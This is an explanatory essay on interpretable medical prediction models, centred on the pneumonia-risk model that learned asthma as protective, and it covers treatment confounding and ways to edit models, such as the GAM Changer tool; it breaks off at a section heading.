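# Dangerous patterns found by inspecting transparent prediction models

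## What does it mean to read a whole model?

A prediction model is a formula that uses facts about a person to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a patient with pneumonia will die, whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, or whether a welfare claim is fraudulent. Hospitals, courts and public agencies use these estimates to decide whom to admit, release or investigate.

Some of these formulas are simple enough that a person can write out the whole calculation, as a short sum, a list of rules or a set of graphs, and follow it from start to finish. These are transparent models, also called glass-box or interpretable models. The rest are black-box models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses that label both for formulas too complicated for anyone to understand and for formulas that an owner keeps secret. A secret formula may be quite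 simple, but the people it scores can't see it.

Developers train a model on records of past cases whose outcomes are already known. They choose a target variable (the quantity to predict) and run a procedure that adjusts the model's formula until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes. They usually hold back some records to test the model. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used 46 facts about each of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Such a model was meant to identify high-risk patients for hospital admission and let low-risk patients recover at home.

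A model learns only from its training records, and a pattern can be true in those records and still be a bad guide to action. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) mentions that a visit from a priest can correlate strongly with death. A model that uses the visit will predict well in hospitals that record such visits, but nobody should plan treatment around the visit. The danger is greater when the model's estimate changes the care that produced the pattern. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so a model trained on those records counted asthma as protective. A hospital that followed the model might have sent these patients home. This problem, in which a group looks low-risk in the data because it got better or earlier care, is called treatment confounding.

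### Log-odds

Many transparent models add up contributions on a scale called log-odds, because a few large percentages would soon add up to more than 100. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and log-odds of about −2.2. A log-odds score s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−s).

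A score of −2.2 on the log-odds scale is a risk of 10%. Adding −0.5 to that score lowers the risk to 6.3%, a drop of 3.7 percentage points, while adding +0.5 raises it to 15.4%, an increase of 5.4 points. For someone who starts at a score of 0, which is a 50% risk, adding −0.5 lowers the risk to 38%, a drop of 12 points. A modest-looking dip in one of a model's graphs can therefore mean a large change in risk for a very sick patient and hardly any for a healthy one.

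### Logistic regression, points and rules

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and treats the total as log-odds. The Mayo model, a small real example, estimates the chance that a spot on the lung is cancer. It comes from the records of 629 patients seen at the Mayo Clinic in the United States between 1984 and 1986, and *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules* gives the whole formula. The log-odds start at −6.8272 and rise by 0.0391 for each year of age and 0.1274 for each millimetre of the spot's diameter. They also rise by 0.7917 for a history of smoking, 1.3388 for an earlier cancer, 1.0407 if the spot has spiky edges and 0.7838 if it is in an upper lobe.

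For a 60-year-old smoker with a smooth 15 mm spot in an upper lobe and no earlier cancer, the total is −0.99, which means a 27% risk. If the spot had spiky edges, the total would be 0.05 and the risk 51%. A lung specialist can check all six weights against experience in a minute or two, and would be unlikely to miss a minus sign in front of smoking.

A scoring system replaces the weights with small whole numbers, so that a doctor can do the sum without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnea that gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for at least 40, and subtracts 6 for being female. Anyone who scores above 1 screens positive. A 62-year-old woman with normal blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 0 and screens negative, while a man with the same age, blood pressure and body mass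 index scores 6 and screens positive. Rudin and colleagues use the term "risk scores" for scoring systems that come with a table converting each total into a probability.

The points do not always come from data. Rudin and colleagues note that experts built some scores from their own judgement, and that others began as logistic regressions whose weights were then rounded. Rounding can seriously harm a score, because many small weights, such as 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25, all become zero, though together they may have mattered.

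Doctors still use such scores, and one point can decide a treatment. The CHADS₂ score estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or clot (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015, *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*). A longer version added several items, including a point for being female. European guidelines removed that point in 2024, and they recommend blood thinners from a score of 2. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* (Boettger, Sedighi and colleagues, 2025) applied the new version to 81 women with atrial fibrillation who had come to hospital with a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack, and 11 of them scored 1 or less. Since every woman in the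 group had already had an attack, the count doesn't measure how many low-scoring women stay well, but it does show how much one visible point can matter.

A rule list does no adding at all. It is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, and the first one that fits a person settles the prediction. Letham and colleagues give one for survival on the Titanic:

- if the passenger is male and an adult, 21%
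- otherwise, if in third class, 44%
- otherwise, if in first class, 96%
- otherwise, 88%

The order of the rules matters because the first rule covers every adult man, and class appears only in later rules. A man in first class therefore gets the same 21% prediction as a man in the crew. A reader can see this and ask whether it is plausible.

### Curves, pairs and the EBM

A straight line is a poor description of many risks. Risk may be flat until 50 and climb after that, or be high at both ends of a blood test and low in the middle. A generalized additive model, or GAM, lets each input have a curve of any shape. Adding terms for pairs of inputs gives a GA2M. The full formula is

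g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability. The link function g converts that probability to log-odds. The baseline b0 is the same for everyone. Each shape function f_j is a curve that shows how one input x_j raises or lowers the risk. Each f_ij does the same for two inputs together and appears as a heat map.

Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line, and a scoring system is the case where the curves are steps with whole-number heights.

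The height of each curve has to be fixed before it can be interpreted, because adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from the whole blood pressure curve would leave every prediction unchanged. Caruana and colleagues fix the heights by making each term average zero over the training patients. A value above zero then means more risk than average, a value below zero means less, and b0 accounts for the overall rate.

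In the pneumonia model, the baseline is about −2.2 in log-odds. The age curve is −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A 45-year-old who is average in every other way therefore has a total of −2.47, a predicted risk of 7.8%, while an otherwise average 86-year-old has a total of −1.85, a risk of 13.6%. The pair term for age and cancer captures an interaction that two separate curves cannot express. The risk it adds is greatest for the youngest patients with cancer and falls with age, while for patients without cancer it rises with age.

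The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is one way to learn such curves. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released it in a free software package, described in *InterpretML* (2019). Training starts with flat curves. The procedure fits a small decision tree to the remaining error using one input, adds a small fraction of that tree to the input's curve, and moves to the next input. It cycles through all the inputs many times, in steps so small that the order of the inputs makes no difference. It can then add terms for the pairs of inputs that most improve the fit. Each finished curve is a lookup table, and a prediction is computed by looking up one value per term and adding them.

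The more terms a model has, the harder it is to read in full. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each of the 46 inputs plus 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and a doctor could go through them all in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, and that model has 4,456 terms. They showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients.

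Irregular terms, as well as size, can make a model hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in an EBM are often so irregular, with sharp local bumps, that nobody can check them against what is known about the subject. Koike instead restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. For one Titanic passenger, who died, a three-term version adds +0.005, −2.012 and +0.097 to a baseline of −0.010, giving a score of −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of the score comes from one heat map, so a reader knows which one to look at. Koike's argument seems a fair criticism of the word "transparent". An EBM with jagged heat maps satisfies the definition because the whole calculation is visible, but a person could read every term and still be unable to say whether it makes sense.

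### What AUC measures

The usual measure of a model's performance is its AUC. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model scored 0.857 on the test patients. This means that if you randomly pick one patient who died and one who lived, the model will have given the higher risk to the one who died about 86 times in 100. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks people. Adding 2 to everyone's log-odds leaves the AUC unchanged but raises a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 45%. Errors like this occur in practice. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to detect past heart attacks among 442,067 Americans who had answered a health survey. Only 5.7% of respondents reported a heart attack, but several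 popular kinds of model, as first trained, gave risks that were off by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. A simple correction removed almost all of the error without changing the AUC.

The same study shows how an AUC can make a model look better than it is. With every input available, all ten models scored about 0.89. Two of the inputs were an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan, which people tend to get once doctors already suspect or know about the problem. Without those two inputs, the scores fell to about 0.84. A reader could catch this from a list of the inputs, without a transparent model.

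Other failures leave no such trace, and an AUC can even go up while care gets worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary cancer centre that has always given radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. To reduce side effects, the centre decides to treat only the patients predicted by a model to live longest. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond best to radiation.

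As a hypothetical example, suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, and that when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. The model's AUC is 0.60. Now suppose the fast group stops receiving radiotherapy and only 20% of them survive six months. Because the groups' survival rates are further apart, the model ranks patients better and its AUC rises to 0.71. A centre that monitored only accuracy would conclude that things were going well.

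### Explanations and audits

Reading a transparent model is different from reading a post-hoc explanation of a black box, which is an approximate account that a separate method produces after training. The common methods all work from the model's predictions. Partial dependence sets one input to the same value in every record and averages the resulting predictions. LIME varies the inputs around a single case and fits a simple formula to the changes in the prediction. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs.

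Bin Tareaf and colleagues could check how accurate these accounts are because their models included an EBM, whose terms can be read directly. They ran LIME on the EBM and compared its ten strongest inputs with the true ten. The overlap was 0.45 (shared items divided by all the items on either list), or about six right out of ten, and more computing did not improve it. A version of SHAP came closer as it used more samples.

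Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, are more favourable to explanation methods. They rebuilt predictors from the explanations alone on 13 real datasets, and the SHAP version reached an average AUC of 0.895, against 0.917 for the black boxes. So a good explanation can capture most of what a model does. But that average covers everybody, and a mistake about a small group of patients would hardly change it. Rudin and colleagues add that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, the explanation could replace it.

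An outside audit tests a model through its predictions or its effects on people, without examining its internals. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes the typical audit of an online system, in which the auditor writes code to send the system requests, collects the answers and publishes an analysis. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such work, defines audits more broadly, as any empirical study of a public algorithmic system for possible problematic behaviour. Audits work on secret models, and they can count the people a system has harmed, which can't be done by inspecting a model's curves.

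An auditor who tests a model by changing its inputs has to know what to look for. If they suspect that a pneumonia model mishandles asthma, they can enter the same patient with and without asthma and compare the predictions. Without that suspicion, they face 46 inputs, which allow about 70 trillion possible patients even if each input is only yes or no. Full inspection means reading every term of a transparent model, so the reader sees the asthma term even if nobody thought to ask about it.

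Reading a whole model has drawbacks. Developers must keep to forms that a person can follow, they may lose some accuracy, and somebody has to do the reading. In medicine, criminal justice, organ allocation and welfare alike, the question is what people can learn from reading a model in full that they cannot learn from accuracy figures and outside tests.

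## What happened with the pneumonia model that counted asthma as protective?

The asthma case comes from a mid-1990s plan to treat more pneumonia patients at home. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell's *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present* puts the number of American cases at three million a year, with 900,000 patients admitted to hospital. Many of those admitted would have recovered at home on antibiotics, more cheaply and comfortably. The Cost-Effective Health-Care project, a group of pneumonia doctors and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a model that could identify these patients.

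*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the group's goal of building a model that doctors could consult when they were unsure about sending a patient home. Ideally, it would need only a few findings and be simple enough to work out on paper. The doctors also wanted it to be cautious enough that no more than about 1 in 100 of the patients it labelled low risk would die.

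The group had the records of the 14,199 patients introduced earlier, who were treated at 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. Because all of them had been in hospital, the records could not show how patients fared at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) state in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that they therefore had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They couldn't test this with a randomised trial, because it would have been unethical to send very sick people home at random. The assumption probably fails for the patients covered by the asthma rule.

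### How the rule learner worked

Ambrosino and colleagues used a program that searched the training records for if-then rules. One of its rules predicted low risk for anyone younger than 23 whose blood oxygen was above 47.5, and another predicted high risk for anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60. A second program then chose a subset of the rules. Every chosen rule that fitted a patient counted toward the prediction, unlike in a rule list, and was weighted by how well it had done on the training records. If the weighted votes tied, the prediction was high risk.

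To make the system cautious, Ambrosino and colleagues penalized it more for labelling a patient low risk who then died than for labelling a survivor high risk. When the two penalties were equal, the system labelled 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 422 of those died. It was right about 90% of the time but useless for its purpose. When the penalty for the first mistake was 30 times as large, the system labelled 1,521 patients low risk and 15 of them died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. Its overall accuracy fell to 45% because it now labelled most of the survivors high risk.

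In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared the rule learner with seven other methods, including logistic regression, a neural network (layers of weighted sums, with the weights adjusted during training) and a method that looks up the most similar past patients. For each method, they counted the deaths among the patients it ranked as safest. Every method had a death rate below 1.5% among its safest 30% of patients, and at every cut-off from 10% to 60% the eight death rates were within one percentage point of each other. They calculated that telling logistic regression apart from any of the others would take about 450,000 patients on average.

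The methods differed much more in size. The smallest model had 9 inputs and 10 fitted numbers, and Cooper and colleagues had already made a first attempt at turning it into a paper form. The neural network had about 600 weights. The rule learner produced between 90 and 427 rules, depending on how cautious its predictions had to be. A single rule was easy to read, but reading all of them would have taken a while.

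Meanwhile, Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell were improving the neural network on the same records. They trained it both to rank patients by risk and to predict about 35 laboratory results that doctors would get only after admission. This method, called multitask learning, gave the network more to learn from. Among the 10% of patients it ranked safest, 0.74% died, compared with 1.40% for an ordinary network. The multitask network became the project's most accurate candidate.

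### The asthma rule

Caruana (2017) gives the fullest account of what happened in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. One night the rule learner learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real in the records, because people with asthma seek help early and hospitals treat them as urgent cases.

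The rule was dangerous in a model that advises which patients can go home, though it might have done no harm in one built for an insurer, who only needs to know how many patients will die.

The researchers then had to decide what to do with the neural network. It had trained on the same patients, so it had very likely learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it to check. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues had criticized neural networks for being hard to inspect and hard to supplement with medical knowledge missing from the training data.

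In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues explain why the project chose logistic regression over the neural network. There were ways to train the asthma pattern out of the network, but the researchers worried about what other faulty patterns it might contain. They give the hypothetical example of pregnant women with pneumonia, who may also get unusually aggressive treatment. A network could learn from this that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending pregnant women home, and the researchers wouldn't know. They had found the asthma pattern only because a different model happened to show it, and they couldn't tell how many other faults that model didn't show.

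The logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight, but that weight was a single number that anyone could read, and a doctor could set it to zero or make it positive.

I think this reasoning holds up, though it had help from the circumstances.

 The network's lead on these patients was small, and the group had wanted something that would fit on paper from the start.

### The 2015 re-analysis

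Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained the 56-term GA2M described in the previous section, using the same patients and the same split into training and test records. The asthma term was again below zero, meaning that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

Two more terms looked suspicious because chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk. Both had been among the inputs in the 1990s, but nobody on the project had noticed a problem with either. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, the cause was earlier and more aggressive care, and they proposed investigating this before removing or redrawing the terms. They did not report having investigated it. In his 2017 account, Caruana named chest pain and heart disease but not chronic lung disease, so the two accounts differ slightly on what the model contained.

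The fear that had kept the old neural network out of use now had some support. Caruana wrote in 2017 that the network had probably learned these patterns too, and that the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

The rule learner's selection method may explain the gap. It kept only rules that were strong enough and covered at least one patient whom no earlier rule had covered. If other rules already covered most patients with chest pain, a chest pain rule could drop out even though the pattern was in the data. This kind of GA2M has a graph for every input, so it includes one for chest pain even if chest pain adds little. Someone could therefore read the whole rule set and still miss a pattern that a more flexible model had learned.

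### One patient near the threshold

A small dip in the graph for one variable can change whether a patient is sent home. Caruana and colleagues show the asthma term only as a graph, on an axis that goes down to −0.4, so this example assumes a value of −0.30 and a hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 5%.

A 45-year-old patient starts at the baseline of −2.20, and the age curve adds −0.27. If the patient's other findings are mildly reassuring and together add −0.35, the total is −2.82, a risk of 5.6%, and the hospital admits the patient. A history of asthma would lower the same patient's total to −3.12, a risk of 4.2%, and the hospital would send the patient home.

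With these numbers, the asthma term changes the decision only for patients whose predicted risk would otherwise be between 5% and about 6.6%. But the model adds its terms together. If chronic lung disease and chest pain also contributed −0.30 each, a patient with all three conditions whose predicted risk would otherwise be 11%, about average for these records, would come out at 4.8% and also be sent home. A reader who judged each of the three graphs separately might find each dip too small to worry about.

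### What retellings get wrong

On the 14,199 pneumonia patients, Caruana and colleagues put the neural network's AUC about 0.02 above that of logistic regression. People who retell the story often quote a larger gap, 0.86 against 0.77, which makes it sound as if the project gave up a lot of accuracy for safety. Those figures come from a different dataset in the same paper.

The larger gap matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. That study followed 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had stayed at home. Its target was also broader than death, since a "dire outcome" meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, shock, or cardiac or respiratory arrest.

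Even there, the gap is better evidence about one regression than about readable models in general. The regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients, 0.828 on 1,200, and 0.774 on the full 1,601. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way they chose its variables may have caused the drop. On the same patients, the rule learner scored 0.851 and a simple Bayes model, which multiplies together the separate evidence from each finding, scored 0.854. Neither was significantly worse than the network.

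The asthma rule probably didn't come from the 2005 study's dataset. Asthma was not among the 22 variables used in the rule learner's final 35 rules there, or among the regression's 102 variables. The choice of target may be part of the reason. The older records counted a patient saved by intensive care simply as a survivor, while the 2005 study counted admission to intensive care for respiratory failure as a bad outcome. So the asthma rule and the large accuracy gap, which retellings present together, most likely come from different patients.

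Nobody observed that the neural network had learned that asthma was protective, though this is also commonly reported. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the network had "certainly" learned it. Caruana was "pretty sure" in a 2017 account, and wrote "probably" in the slides for another talk that year, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. None of the three sources mentions comparing the network's predictions with and without asthma, an obvious test that doesn't require looking inside the network. The inference is still a good one, because logistic regression and the GA2M are quite different from a rule learner, and both found the same effect.

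The asthma rule is poorly documented. Caruana and colleagues cite Ambrosino and colleagues for the rule-learning method, but neither that 1995 paper nor the 1997 comparison includes an asthma rule. In both, asthma is only one of the inputs. The story of the night the rule appeared and the meeting that followed relies on the memory of someone who was there. The pattern in the data is better supported, since it appeared again in the 2015 model.

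The group did not abandon neural networks permanently. The 2005 study, which Caruana co-authored, presents a multitask network as the best of 11 models. It averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each, too many for anyone to read. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following its advice in American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year, and they argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance. They called the estimate preliminary and listed its assumptions at length, but did not mention the asthma problem.

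One of those assumptions was the earlier one about treatment at home. The network advised home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, and five of those also had a dire outcome, so the network looked slightly safer while recommending home treatment for more patients. But 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumed they would have done just as well at home. Cooper and colleagues thought this was reasonable for patients at such low predicted risk, and pointed out that the network took many other facts about each patient into account. The comparison could not show, however, whether some of the 132 looked low-risk because of the care they received.

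No patient is known to have been harmed. The project never used the network on patients, so the asthma patients it sends home in some versions of the story are hypothetical. Doctors did receive a scoring system based on the same hospital records. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used the 14,199 inpatients to derive a rule that sorts people into five risk classes. The rule uses 20 facts about the patient, and asthma is not one of them.

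### Does asthma lower the risk?

The 2015 paper states as fact the doctors' explanation that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. In Caruana's 2017 account, the doctors say that hospitals "probably" admitted such patients immediately, and "possibly" to intensive care. Neither version gives the share of asthma patients who went to intensive care, which would be the most direct check on the explanation.

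Later medical studies of the same question in other patients don't fully agree. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 people with pneumonia over 12 years, of whom 139 had asthma. The asthma patients died about as often as the rest, but there were so few of them that the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

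The asthma patients in that study were also younger, at 57 on average against 66. The original rule that asthma lowers risk compares people with asthma to everyone else, so if they are nine years younger, some of them will survive because of their age. The GA2M has a separate curve for age, and its asthma term was still negative, so age can't be the whole explanation in the 1980s records.

Another possibility is that asthma does protect people a little. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* starts from the idea that asthma keeps certain inflammatory defences switched on, which helps the body contain an infection. In mice that lack the receptor for IL-17, a signalling protein in this system, infections spread more widely and death is more common. The study then examined American hospital records, including those of pneumonia patients, and found a lower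 risk of sepsis and sepsis-related death among people with asthma. If the idea is right, some of the benefit would continue outside hospital. But early treatment could produce the same association in hospital records even if asthma gave no biological protection.

The GA2M's term for chronic lung disease lowers the predicted risk, which conflicts with evidence from another study. *COPD is associated with increased mortality in patients with community-acquired pneumonia* covers 744 patients at two hospitals, 215 of whom had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common form of chronic lung disease. The patients with COPD died more often. COPD doesn't exactly match the model's category, and the hospitals and years differ, so the study doesn't prove the term wrong, but it does give a doctor who sees its graph a good reason to distrust it.

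## Was the asthma pattern an error, and can it be edited out?

The asthma pattern described the records correctly. But the records only show who died under the care doctors gave at the time, and a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know whether that patient would die if sent home.

### Treatment confounding in numbers

Suppose a region has 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma, and that their chance of dying depends on where they are treated. The numbers are invented.

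| | At home | Ordinary ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| No asthma | 12% | 10% | 4% |

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous in every column. The region's doctors know this, so they send all 1,000 asthma patients to intensive care, where 50 die. They put the other 9,000 patients on ordinary wards, where 900 die. A developer trains a model on these records, which list each patient's conditions and whether they died, but not the type of ward. The model predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else, so having asthma lowers the score by 0.75 in log-odds.

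The hospitals adopt the model and send home anyone with a predicted risk below 6%. All the asthma patients go home, and 200 of them die instead of 50. The other 9,000 patients stay on the wards as before.

Testing the model on held-back records would not have given any warning, because the same doctors treated those patients in the same way. In the 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana points out that a model gets high accuracy on a test set for learning patterns like this one.

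In the same slides, Caruana argues that whether a model is correct depends on its use, and that the unedited pneumonia model is good for a health insurer. In the invented region, an insurer budgeting for next year would want the 5% figure, since about 50 asthma patients will die. If somebody deleted the asthma term to make the model safer, the insurer would expect more than 90 deaths. But the 5% forecast holds only while hospitals keep rushing asthma patients to intensive care.

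### Deleting or redrawing the curve

Caruana and colleagues propose repairing the finished model by either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

The asthma term is easy to delete because the model is a sum, so removing one term doesn't change the others. Removing it also doesn't change the average prediction, because each term averages zero over the training patients. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma and the asthma term is −0.30 for them. The term must then be +0.033 for everyone else. With a baseline of −2.20, an otherwise average patient has a risk of 7.6% with asthma and 10.3% without it. Deleting the term makes both risks 10.0%, which is also the average risk before the edit.

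The same predictions could come from a model with a baseline of −2.167 and an asthma term of −0.333 for people with asthma and 0 for everyone else. Deleting the term from that version would put everybody at 10.3%, so the average would rise for no good reason. (Centring keeps the average exactly constant only in log-odds. In percentages there is a small discrepancy, which is negligible here.)

Deleting the asthma term means assuming that a patient with asthma has the same risk as an otherwise identical patient without it. This is probably still too optimistic, because the pneumonia doctors thought asthma was a serious risk factor. In the invented region, deleting the term gives a typical asthma patient a predicted risk of about 9.3%, which is high enough for admission but well below their true risk at home of 20%. An asthma patient whose other findings halve the odds of dying would have a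 predicted risk of 4.9% and be sent home, where their true risk would be about 11%.

Redrawing the curve could fix this, but somebody has to choose the new height. The table for the invented region shows that asthma adds 0.61 to the log-odds at home, but this number can't be worked out from the hospitals' records. Another region could have exactly the same 10,000 records and an at-home risk for asthma patients of 15% or 40%. The correct curve would be different in each region, and no analysis of the records could tell them apart, so the number has to come from doctors' judgement or other studies. Even a lung specialist's rough guess is likely to be more accurate than a figure with the wrong sign.

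After either repair, the model still doesn't predict risk at home, because the baseline and all the other curves describe patients in hospital. In the invented region, people without asthma also do worse at home, 12% compared with 10%, and editing the asthma curve doesn't correct their predictions.

### Changing the training data

The other repairs involve retraining the model. Caruana and colleagues list three that the 1990s project could have tried on its neural network, which had no curve to edit.

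One way to edit out the asthma pattern is to remove the asthma column and retrain. This works only if no other input carries the same information, which is rarely true in medical data. The pneumonia records, for example, have separate columns for wheezing and chronic lung disease. Suppose that in the invented region 80% of asthma patients and 10% of the others wheeze, and that wheezing itself makes no difference to survival. Without the asthma column, wheezing looks protective, because the 1,700 people who wheeze have a death rate of 7.6%, compared with 9.9% for the rest. The error now appears in the wheezing curve, where a reader is less likely to recognise it, and it also lowers the predicted risk of 900 wheezing patients who don't have asthma and never went to intensive care.

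The pneumonia data reveal asthma even more directly. Cooper and colleagues list ten diseases among the inputs, including asthma, followed by a count of how many a patient has. Subtracting the other nine diseases from the count recovers asthma. A logistic regression retrained without the asthma column could therefore reproduce the old asthma weight exactly, by putting a negative weight on the count and adding the same amount back to each of the other nine diseases.

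Caruana advises developers to keep suspicious inputs in the model during training, let it become as biased as it can, and edit the terms afterwards. Most of the asthma effect will then probably appear in the asthma curve, where a person can see it and remove it. Training can still spread some of the effect across related inputs, so someone who deletes the asthma term should also check wheezing, chronic lung disease and the disease count.

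Another option is to leave asthma patients out of the training data. If a hospital then uses the model on asthma patients, it scores them like everyone else, much as deletion does. This makes sense only with a separate rule for asthma patients, such as admitting all of them. It also depends on complete records. Cooper and colleagues note that their database used the same code for a normal finding and for one that the medical record didn't mention, so patients with unrecorded asthma would have stayed in the data.

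The last option in the list is to relabel asthma patients as deaths, to reflect the care they needed. The model would then never recommend sending one home, however mild the illness. In the invented region, the number of patients labeled as deaths would double from 950 to 1,900. Caruana and colleagues themselves complain that this confuses care with death.

Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, describe a more careful version, which counts either the event or the treatment as the outcome. Their example is a model that predicts death from heart disease, a heart attack, or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, on the assumption that many patients who had the procedure would otherwise have had a heart attack. They warn that such a model cannot guide the decision to start the treatment, because its predictions hold only while doctors keep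 treating people as before.

### Forcing a curve to rise

For an input with many values, such as age, an editor can require that the curve never fall. The usual method merges neighbouring steps that are in the wrong order and replaces them with their average, weighted by the number of patients. If a curve has a height of 0.30 for 900 patients, 0.50 for the next 90 and 0.20 for the oldest 10, the last two steps merge at 0.47. This is the smallest change that keeps the curve from falling.

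The repair assumes that the risk rises with the input, and an expert has to decide whether it does. It would be wrong for body temperature, where both very low and very high values are dangerous. It can also lower the predicted risk of people whose original score was fine, as it does here for the 90 patients at 0.50.

For asthma, which has only two values, this method gives the same result as deleting the term. The curve goes down where it should go up, so the method merges the two steps at their weighted average, which is zero for a centred term. The method can remove the wrong sign, but it cannot determine how much asthma should raise the predicted risk.

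### GAM Changer

Until recently, people had to write code to make such edits. In *GAM Changer* (2021), Wang, Kale and colleagues presented a prototype tool for editing a GAM's curves on screen. They tested a fuller version in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). Caruana co-authored both papers.

A user of GAM Changer selects part of a curve and can drag it, draw a straight line through it, force it to rise or fall, level it with its neighbours, or set it to zero. One panel shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy, for all patients or only for those in the selected part. Another shows what else these patients tend to have in common. The tool logs each edit with a note on the reason, and the user can undo any edit. The user has to confirm every edit before saving the model.

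In the 2022 paper, a researcher edited the pneumonia model during a video call with a doctor and two colleagues. They deleted the asthma effect by changing its score from −0.2 to 0 in the prototype's version of the model. They also raised the curve for patients over 100, whose predicted risk had dropped to that of people 30 years younger. This second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two fewer correct predictions. The tool showed that the 28 were disproportionately women.

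The accuracy panel can catch an accidental edit that ruins the model, but it can't show whether the asthma edit was right, because the patients used for checking received the same preferential treatment as those used for training. A correct repair therefore lowers the measured accuracy for these patients. Wang and colleagues accept that accuracy is a secondary measure here, and that the real test would be how an edited model performs in its intended use.

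They also edited a model trained on 26,564 children to predict who would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor on the team flattened a dip in predicted risk between 103 and 104 °F, suspecting it came from doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. The doctor decided against straightening the risk curve for fast breathing, because that would have removed a plateau typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis. Throughout, the doctor preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a prostate cancer model the other way, since false alarms do more harm there. The edits therefore reflect both medical knowledge and a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

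Their evaluation was small and assessed the tool more than the edits. They recruited seven data scientists through the online issue board of a GAM software package, so all of them already used such models. Each spent about an hour with a model of loan repayment. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment.

The participants' disagreements are more informative than their ratings. The loan model gave a lower chance of repayment to people with almost no debt. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, because such people have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. Another would not edit the trend without asking finance experts, and another kept it but smoothed its bumps. One participant thought retraining a model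 until it produced acceptable results was more objective than editing it by hand, and another worried that editing would let anyone add whatever relationship they liked. The study did not measure whether any edited model led to better decisions, and Wang and colleagues say their safeguards can't prevent harmful or malicious edits.

### The wrong question

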